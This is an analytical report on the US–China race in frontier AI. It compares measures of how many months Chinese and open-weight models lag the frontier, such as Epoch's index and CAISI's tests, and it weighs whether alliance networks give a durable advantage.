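# How fast rivals copy frontier AI, and whether alliances give a lasting advantage

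## The two claims and the terms they use

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and so are the companies inside each country. American companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, sell the strongest models. Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. Two claims are common in the debate about what an advantage in this competition is worth. The fast-copying claim is that a lead in AI models lasts only months because rivals soon match it. The alliance claim is that a network of allies and partners gives a lasting advantage because it is slow to copy. Most people who make either claim write from the United States, and the alliance claim is usually an American argument about America's own allies and partners.

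Even before today's chatbots, a 2018 study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, allowed for two possible futures, as Axios reported in *Unlocking AI could upend geopolitics* (2018). China might gain a first-mover advantage and keep it, or AI might prove easy to copy, in which case the leading powers would have to share influence with countries as small as Israel and Singapore.

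### Models, compute and lags

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of internal numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the program performs well. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several competing definitions. Some laws go by the amount of calculation used in training. A California act in force since January 2026 covers developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model and have revenue above $500 million a year, according to the law firm Steptoe in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) goes by capability alone, so its boundary moves as the technology advances. Capability is the better measure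 for questions about catching up, because a follower that found a way to train with less calculation could match the leader's best model and still fall below a fixed legal threshold.

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs models. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) includes the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the energy systems that power them. Unlike an idea, compute has a location and an owner, and few firms can supply it. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) name three that the rest of the industry depends on: ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines; TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer; and Nvidia, an American chip designer.

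Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and can cut off a user's access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run them, and the developers cannot take them back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) stresses that this includes people in countries that could not build a frontier model themselves. But downloading a model does not give anyone the skill or compute to train the next one.

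People usually compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as mathematics problems to solve or software faults to repair. Benchmarks cost little to run and are repeatable, but they leave out a good deal. The International AI Safety Report warned in 2026 of an "evaluation gap", meaning that scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, as Computer Weekly reported in *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

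The gap between a leader (the country or firm with the most capable model) and a follower is the difference in their benchmark scores, measured in points. The lag is the time between the leader reaching some level and the follower reaching it, measured here in months. Suppose the leader gains one point a month and the follower is six points behind. The follower is where the leader was six months ago, so the lag is six months. If both then speed up to two points a month and stay six points apart, the lag falls to three months. A gap can also close because the leader has already answered nearly every question on the test and has little room left to improve.

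Neither number measures how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development, treats this as a separate quantity called catch-up time, the number of months for which the leader could halt and still be ahead. Catch-up time can be longer than the lag because part of a follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the follower has less left to learn as it closes in on a leader that has halted.

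Release dates also make the lag harder to measure, because companies have new models in-house before they sell them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models firms that agree to slow down, therefore assumes that rivals can observe a new capability only after a delay. The lag between two public releases may be longer or shorter than the lag between the laboratories.

### The claim that a lead lasts only months

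Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, makes a strong form of the fast-copying claim in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Dotterrer writes that rivals in earlier technology races needed years or decades to reproduce a discovery, but that in AI the time has shrunk to "months or even weeks".

Dotterrer compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, because governments could withhold enriched uranium and precision machinery. AI ideas spread at least as freely, through published papers, open-weight releases and researchers who change jobs. But Dotterrer argues that the materials for AI are harder to withhold, because chips are sold commercially around the world in growing numbers and export controls on them have proved porous. A discovery therefore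 gives its owner only a brief head start, and the advantage passes to whoever puts AI to use fastest.

Dotterrer also calls compute the most tangible prerequisite for acting on a breakthrough. If governments can keep enough chips from a rival, AI looks more like the nuclear case than the essay suggests.

Some supporters of the claim do not want the United States to race harder. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin draws on 35 years of building technology businesses in China and argues for narrower export controls and for talks with Beijing on safety. But Graylin agrees with Dotterrer that "any software-based advantage is temporary".

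How quickly a rival can replicate a capability depends on what "replicate" means, and it can mean at least three things. The easiest is matching a test score, which a follower can sometimes do by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Mastering the method is harder, because the follower's engineers must understand how to build such a model from the start, and so be able to build its successor. The third is fielding the same working capability, so that an army, a ministry or a company relies on the model for real work. Fielding requires security approval, trained staff and hardware in the right place, all of which a follower may lack even if its model scores well.

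According to reports that Graylin cites, the US military planned operations against Iran in 2026 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was by then 20 months old. Newer models existed, but military certification, which can take more than a year, had fallen behind. The Chinese company DeepSeek had caught up with the American frontier on tests about a year before these operations, when it released a model in January 2025 that, in Dotterrer's judgement, rivalled the best American systems. This case does not show how quickly China's forces field what Chinese companies build, but it does mean that a lag in test scores alone is a poor guide to a lag in military capability.

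### The claim that alliances last

In *Balancing a Bigger China*, Rush Doshi argues that among industrial states of similar productivity, the larger ones tend to win over time, as Germany and the United States did when they overtook Britain. China now exceeds the United States in population, manufacturing and much else, but the United States and its partners together exceed China in economic output, manufacturing, defence spending and research. Doshi and Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, call this pooled capacity "allied scale" in their 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, *Underestimating China*.

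The network would be slow to copy because of what its members do, not because of its size. Building ships and making advanced chips, for example, depend on decades of investment and on skills that nobody can download. Phillips-Robins and colleagues apply this idea to AI, arguing that the United States relies on its partners for "capabilities that no amount of domestic investment could quickly replicate" and that a coalition of democracies could lead the whole chain from minerals to data centres. Kucik and Botting (2026), in *The Architecture of Trust*, expect the winner to be the coalition that deploys the most trusted AI ecosystem, rather than the country with the best model.

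An alliance network here means a state's defence treaties together with its looser agreements on technology and supply. Its members have taken on very different obligations:

- Treaty allies, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of NATO, have mutual defence commitments with the United States.
- Partners who sign declarations have agreed to cooperate, often without binding duties. The main example in AI is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the AI supply chain. The US official Jacob Helberg described it as "not a containment strategy but a construction strategy" in the Washington Examiner's *America's AI race against China gets a boost*.
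- Customers buy or use a country's AI. They may have promised nothing at all, and they can leave when a better offer comes.

Writers often combine these groups. Doshi's coalition includes India, Mexico and Taiwan, none of which has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* uses a "G7+" bloc that excludes India and includes Israel. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want only "a loose network of partners" with no formal structure. Taiwan's lack of a treaty matters most, because American chip designers depend on a manufacturer there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) assessed seven formal allies and concluded that not all are equally suited to competition with China.

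### When an advantage counts as durable

An advantage is durable if a rival cannot match or get around it within several years and its holder can still use it when needed. The same three questions test whether a lead in models or an alliance is durable.

How long a rival would need to build an equivalent model depends on which kind of replication is meant. China presumably could not build an equivalent alliance by recruiting Japan or the Netherlands in any planning period that matters, but it may not need one if it can make the goods at home. Rhodium Group considers China the only country with a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across every layer of the technology, from raw materials to applications.

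A change of policy or government could weaken the advantage. Some years ago Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, called America's alliances "a proven asset" but warned that they could become "a wasting asset". Since then the second Trump administration has raised tariffs on allies and threatened to seize territory from a NATO member. Doshi acknowledges the damage but thinks the alliance system can recover, as it did after the Vietnam War and the invasion of Iraq. AI policy has also been unstable. In January 2025 the Biden administration set tiered limits on exporting compute to most of the world, which the Trump administration then rescinded. Masoud observes that allies plan in decades, so such swings make a supplier less attractive.

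A country may hold an advantage but be unable to use it when needed. In Stanford FSI's *To Counter China's Scale, the U.S. Must Build Allied Scale*, Doshi says that in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, and the United States walked back parts of its own export controls. The United States still had its advantage in technology, but using it had become too damaging. Using an advantage can also weaken it. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026) reports that foreign governments fear an American "kill switch" on the AI systems they buy, and that this fear pushes them towards suppliers of their own. They have already seen something similar happen. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users within days of launch, after the discovery of a way past its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown.

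### What depends on the answer

Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every confident AI policy rests on an assumption, often a hidden one, about how easy breakthroughs are to copy. In their account, the value of export controls depends on this assumption. They judge chip controls essentially useless if China develops its own supply of compute. If China catches up by theft or distillation, controls still slow it down somewhat. If frontier capability depends on hardware, data and experienced people together, protecting those inputs becomes central to strategy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* concludes from a narrowing lead that the United States should win customers and allies before China can offer a credible alternative.

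Military planners face a choice between guarding discoveries and speeding up their use. Dotterrer favours speed, arguing that rivals are gaining the same capability every week a model spends in testing. If a lead lasted for years, a slower and more careful approval process would sacrifice much less of the advantage.

The length of a lead also limits how much its holder can slow down without losing it. The essay series Situational Awareness, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a leader can use some of its margin to be more cautious. In Gan's model, a leader can pause alone only until the follower catches up. Both sides can pause for longer if each can detect a secret advance by the other and respond before the other benefits from it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay before rivals can see a new capability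 makes it more tempting to break an agreement, because the cheater can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

### Why the claims are not independent

The two claims are hard to judge separately because allied firms make some of the inputs that determine how fast a follower can catch up. Rhodium Group points out that American dominance in advanced chips depends on foreign manufacturers and on single suppliers of equipment and materials in Asia and Europe. China's leading model builders name scarce compute as a core constraint. If allied governments withhold chips and chipmaking machines, and the restrictions hold, China's lag should be longer. The length of the lag would then partly reflect how well the allied network acts together.

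The speed of copying also affects how much alliances are worth. If followers can reach the frontier with few advanced chips, control over chips matters less, which weakens one of the best reasons for valuing the allies who make them. Fast copying also gives customers an alternative, because a government that fears losing access to a closed American model can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. Export controls may even cause their own effect to fade sooner. Graylin argues that they have sped up China's work on domestic chips, though these remain one to two generations behind the best Western products.

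## What public benchmarks show about the lag

The research group Epoch AI combines the scores of hundreds of models into one of the main public measures of the lag, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that has led this index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average, though the lag varied from four to 14 months. Other estimates based on public scores range from five weeks to nine months, sometimes for the same model.

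### How the index merges many tests

A single test can only separate models within a limited range of ability. Weak models fail nearly all of a hard test, strong models pass nearly all of an easy one, and few models have taken every test. The ECI deals with this by using item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it carries over to AI. Each model has one overall capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, a, which sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of the theory:

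predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the recorded scores. In Anthropic's own version of the index, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a difficulty just under 130. The capability of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, implies a score slightly below 50% on that test. Its actual score was 50.4%.

The scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and all other scores are relative to these. A single score also hides differences between skills, such as when a follower has caught up in programming but remains well behind in mathematics.

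### Reading a lag from the scores

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag American ones by finding, for each day, the best Chinese model available and working out how long ago the best American model last had the same score or a lower one. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The longest lag, 14 months, ran from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, nine months after o3's release, according to scores Epoch AI published later.

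Epoch's figures for open-weight models are lower. In October 2025, it found an average lag of three months, using data back to January 2023. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the open-weight group also includes American and French models, such as Meta's Llama series, which is one reason its average lag is shorter than seven months.

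The May figure also uses a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time, to see how much chance might have affected the results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. If Epoch had instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would have been six months.

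Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and has 151.60 points in Epoch's May table. GPT-5 Pro, the leader in October 2025, has slightly fewer, at 150.21. The first model released with a higher score than Kimi K2.6 was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which has 153.45 points and came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 followed 153 days later, a lag of about five months.

The other method converts the gap in points into months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which has 159.35 points, 7.75 more than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 a month. Dividing 7.75 by 1.17 gives a lag of 6.6 months.

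The two methods give different answers because the frontier rises in jumps rather than along a straight line. Of the 7.75 points between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6, 5.90 separate GPT-5.5 Pro from Gemini 3 Pro. At 14 points a year, that gap takes 5.1 months to cover, almost exactly the time between those two releases. The other 1.85 points are Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6. The second method adds 1.6 months for this lead, while the first leaves it out because it counts from Gemini 3 Pro's release.

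The points method also gives less stable results. On the day Kimi K2.6 came out, the leader was still GPT-5.4 Pro, and the same calculation would have given 5.3 months. Epoch also refits the index as new test results arrive. By September, Kimi K2.6 had slipped to 151.00 and GPT-5.5 Pro had risen to 161.71, which widened the gap to 9.2 months though neither model had changed. The date-based lag stayed at five months because Gemini 3 Pro was still the first model to score above Kimi K2.6.

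The table shows the results of both methods, using the September scores, for Kimi K2.6 and for Kimi K3, the larger model that Moonshot released on 16 July. It also includes a stricter date-based count, which starts from the last frontier model the follower had passed.

| Way of measuring the lag | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time since a frontier model first scored higher | 5.0 months | 4.4 months |
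| Time since the release of the last frontier model it passed | 6.4 months | 5.3 months |
| Gap to the leader, at 14 points a year | 9.2 months | 4.4 months |

By the points method, Kimi K3 halved the lag. By the first date-based method, it gained less than three weeks.

Over a longer period, the lag has shrunk mainly because the frontier sped up. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year. In mid-May 2024, when the lag was 14 months, the best Chinese model in the September table was about four points behind the leader. In July 2026, when the lag was four to five months, Kimi K3 was five points behind. China's lag shrank by about two thirds while the gap in points grew slightly, so its catching up was weaker than it looks from the lag alone.

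scaling01 extended the Chinese trend to 161 points, the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched that April. This gives something closer to Gan's catch-up time, which assumes that the leader stops advancing. The trend reaches 161 points in March 2027, about eight months after Kimi K3, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. The estimate assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same rate without newer American models to learn from.

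### Four readings from late 2026

In October 2026 the research service Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 3% behind American ones on LiveBench, a public benchmark, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a much wider gap on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It also warned that the lag could reach nine months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

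These figures can all be true because they measure different things. Raschka counts how many days an open-weight model took to match a closed model's earlier score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. That release widened the gap in points but did not change how long Kimi had taken to match an earlier leader, so a lag of three months is compatible with a gap of 18 points.

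The nine-month lag is a forecast by Tom's Hardware, which started from a September estimate of three to six months and reasoned that the lag would grow to nine if American companies' defences against distillation slowed Chinese developers further. Tom's Hardware also attributes the lag to tighter access to chips. The scores in the article don't test either cause, and none of them shows a nine-month lag.

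Artificial Analysis had changed its tests shortly before it measured the 18-point gap. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 23 October the new Kimi model had 55 points on the index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. A month later Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. It most likely dropped because of the revised tests, which gave Chinese models somewhat lower marks in areas such as avoiding false answers. The gap therefore grew from three points to 18 partly because Anthropic released a stronger model and partly because the tests changed. These scores alone don't show how much each contributed, since the revision probably changed the leaders' scores too.

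### Why a percentage is not a length of time

Bloomberg Intelligence's 3% gap comes from a score of 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. Converting that gap into a lag requires knowing when the leading score was last 81.1. DeepSeek could be a month or a year behind, depending on how long the leaders took to gain those 2.3 points.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Kimi K2.6 scored 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro in Epoch's May table. If Epoch subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would become 13%, but the order of the models and the lag would stay the same. LiveBench has a similar ambiguity. If we treat its scores as marks out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 marks and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so one could equally report that DeepSeek's lost 14% more.

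The fall from 15% to 3% during 2026 suggests that DeepSeek's new model was strong on these tasks. The model ranked sixth in the world, though only three of the 15 ranked models were Chinese. For the reasons above, the fall does not mean that the lag shrank to a fifth of its earlier length.

### How long a ranking lasts

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. A rank shows how many models are ahead but not how far ahead they are. When several companies release models with similar scores, a follower can drop six places in two months without its lag changing much.

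Third place also depended on the choice of tests. In Epoch AI's September table, seven models older than Kimi K3 have higher scores, which would have made it eighth on release. Scaling01 measured Kimi K3's lag by comparing it with the models just above and below it, and got 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights in its index, and at the time 58% of the total came from short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with software tools. Scaling01 considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. That seems fair, and it means the shorter lag is more relevant for some buyers.

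Kimi K3 got its best result on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. NDTV reported in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* that the model topped the site's coding leaderboard within hours, a first for a Chinese model. But votes measure what people prefer, and a model that designs attractive web pages may not be good at harder tasks. Tunguz (2026), an investor, charted the general Arena ratings of the best open-weight and closed models from 2023. Closed models began with a very large lead. After DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, the two groups had similar ratings for nearly a year, and then newer American models pulled ahead again.

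Forecasts from these trends have done no better than the rankings. Jamie Dborin, a software company founder, extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis index and titled the resulting forecast *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. On that day, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was three months behind.

A September report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, can be extrapolated in the same way. As Tom's Hardware explained in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla used data from the research organisation METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. Mozilla put the lag at 4.4 months and found that task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, the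 open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's missed prediction is a reason not to count on that. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

### Biases in the tests

Developers publish the results that suit them. Moonshot reported results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noted that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested long documents, cybersecurity or biology. The set also included little serious mathematics. Epoch later tested the model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

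The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, and most likely six. He expected it to perform worse in practice than on benchmarks. He also noted that Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort, a setting where it typically uses far more computation than its American rivals need on similar tests.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that these models lag by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

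Saturated tests, which the leading models have nearly completed, can hide progress. On the curve that the ECI uses, an improvement that lifts a score from 50% to 62% would lift a score of 95% only to about 97%. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore compares each generation of models on the tests of its own time. On that basis, DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, with 94.1 points against 95.5. But GPT-4o was no longer the leading model, because OpenAI had released o1 nine days before DeepSeek V3. Epoch places o1 more than nine points above DeepSeek V3.

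Users also need the hardware to run the open-weight models that score highest. In Mozilla's figures, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server is 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip is 23 points below. The practical lag is therefore longer than the published lag for a small company or government office that wants to run a model on its own machines.

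### Release dates and unreleased models

A model's release date can be ambiguous. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the model's weights by 4 November. Counting from the second date adds 12 days to the lag. American companies also tend to spend longer on safety testing before a release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to China's true lag.

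Leaders sometimes hold back their strongest models. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, or an early version of it, from 24 February 2026. The company launched it in April through a special programme, and did not release Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, until June. Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. The best public model on 24 February scored about 156. If the estimate is right, Anthropic was about five points ahead of the public frontier, or four months at the usual rate of progress.

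A hidden model of this kind makes the true gap in points larger than the public one. It does not change the date-based lag of a follower still well below it, such as Kimi K3, which was not close to 161, because that lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's level. The date-based lag is too short only if American companies held the models that Kimi K3 matched for longer before release than Moonshot held Kimi K3, and then by the difference between the two periods.

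Scaling01 went further and argued in July that nobody would be talking about China catching up if OpenAI and Anthropic had already released GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Both models were out by October. Willison reported that each scored 53 on the version of the Artificial Analysis index then in use, two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. For at least a few weeks, the releases did not bear out Scaling01's argument, although Moonshot had needed a newer model to reach its score and the revised index soon put it well behind the leader again.

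## What government and held-out tests show

Most of the tests behind the public indices use questions that anyone can read. Governments and some research groups also run tests with hidden questions, and followers usually lag further behind on these. In spring 2026, DeepSeek's own results implied that its V4 Pro model was about two months behind the frontier. A US government agency, using some hidden questions, measured a lag of eight months. On hacking tasks, which the American and British governments both test, most estimates of the lag for the best open-weight models of 2026 fall between four and seven months.

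### Why a private test can give a different lag

Models learn from vast amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model can score points by remembering them, which testers call contamination. Held-out tests, whose questions the tester keeps private, make contamination harder. They also make it harder to tune a model to the test.

Memory can account for a large share of a good score. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on finding flaws in open-source software. According to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The test's rules allowed this, but it is unclear whether the model discovered the flaws or already knew the code.

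Contamination changes the measured lag only if it helps one side more than the other. It seems to help followers more, since *How far behind are open models?* found longer lags on private tests. The lag was also longer on a test that developers have had little time to prepare for. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open-weight models were about seven months behind, compared with four months on Epoch's general index in May.

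Private tests have drawbacks too, since outsiders can't check the questions for errors or bias. The questions may also leak, because testing a closed American model normally means sending them to outside servers. Testers can run open-weight Chinese models on their own machines, so any leak is more likely to help the American companies.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other was a set of abstract reasoning tasks from ARC-AGI-2. CAISI calls this set "semi-private" because a few third parties may have seen the tasks.

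CAISI ran the model on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It checked the set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond. On tasks that require a series of actions, it gave every model the same tools and the same limit on how much text the model could process.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
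| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software rewriting (PortBench) | Held-out | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science (FrontierScience) | Public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | Held-out | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | Public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
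| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The overall scores come from the formula behind the ECI, but without a separate slope for each test. With θ for a model's capability and δ for a task's difficulty, it becomes:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A given rise in capability therefore multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the results so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

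GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times DeepSeek's (3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5). Given the margins of error on the two scores, the multiple could be anywhere from about 10 to 16. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance, but if DeepSeek's chance is already 97%, GPT-5.5's is only slightly higher, at more than 99%.

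The models' mathematics scores are therefore nearly level partly because those tests are saturated. No single test in the table shows a twelvefold difference; the largest, on the hacking test, is about fivefold. Each test mixes tasks that both models usually solve with tasks that neither usually solves, which brings their average scores closer together.

### Eight months or two

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. By DeepSeek's own figures, it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The difference came mainly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report left out PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking test, the three tests on which its model did worst against GPT-5.5.

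GPT-5.5 led by seven percentage points on the public software test and by 34 on the held-out one. Contamination may have narrowed the gap on the public test, but it may explain only part of the difference because the two tests involve different kinds of work. The hacking test has the widest gap of all, even though CAISI's July report lists it as public, so the type of task seems to matter at least as much as whether the questions are public.

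The overall lag of eight months is also an average across very uneven skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although its overall score was 199 points lower.

### Objections to CAISI's results

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. The White House's AI Action Plan told the agency to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspected a political agenda behind the 2026 result as well, pointing out that the gap had stayed steady on the independent Artificial Analysis index.

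Chinese editors have made a similar complaint about American assessments in general. The business site Huxiu published a translation of a Center for a New American Security report under the headline *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), roughly "US hawks' report makes a rare admission of losing on two fronts". The report put China's lag at three to 12 months and urged the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major model release. The editors wrote that the report did not represent objective fact and that talk of security threats is ultimately a way to lobby for holding China back.

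CAISI's choice of tests is also open to question. It weighted the five domains equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only test of abstract reasoning, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together. An evaluator who gave mathematics more weight would have found a shorter lag.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. That rules out dropping tests on which the Chinese model did well, but it doesn't show that the suite was balanced to begin with. DeepSeek's selection may be unbalanced too, and DeepSeek made no such commitment. On balance, CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag is more credible. It is also close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months for Chinese models, which does not depend on CAISI.

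The cost comparisons are less convincing. In 2025, CAISI reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. Cybernews, in *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*, objected that CAISI had compared DeepSeek's huge V3.1 with the relatively small GPT-5-mini. In 2026, CAISI compared V4 Pro with another small model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

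CAISI had first excluded American models that cost significantly more per unit of text, which removed the comparisons where DeepSeek would save a buyer the most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a larger American model, Claude Opus 4.5. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, at advertised prices.

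### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI's later results make it less likely that its tests were designed to make China look weak. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of four months. CAISI also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

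The fall from eight months to six does not cleanly measure progress, because the test suite had changed. The results table no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly. On PortBench, which remained, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

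Public rankings and government tests can diverge widely, as they did for Kimi K3. In July 2026, the model came third on the Artificial Analysis index. That same month, the American and British agencies jointly tested its hacking ability, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model significantly below the most recent frontier models.

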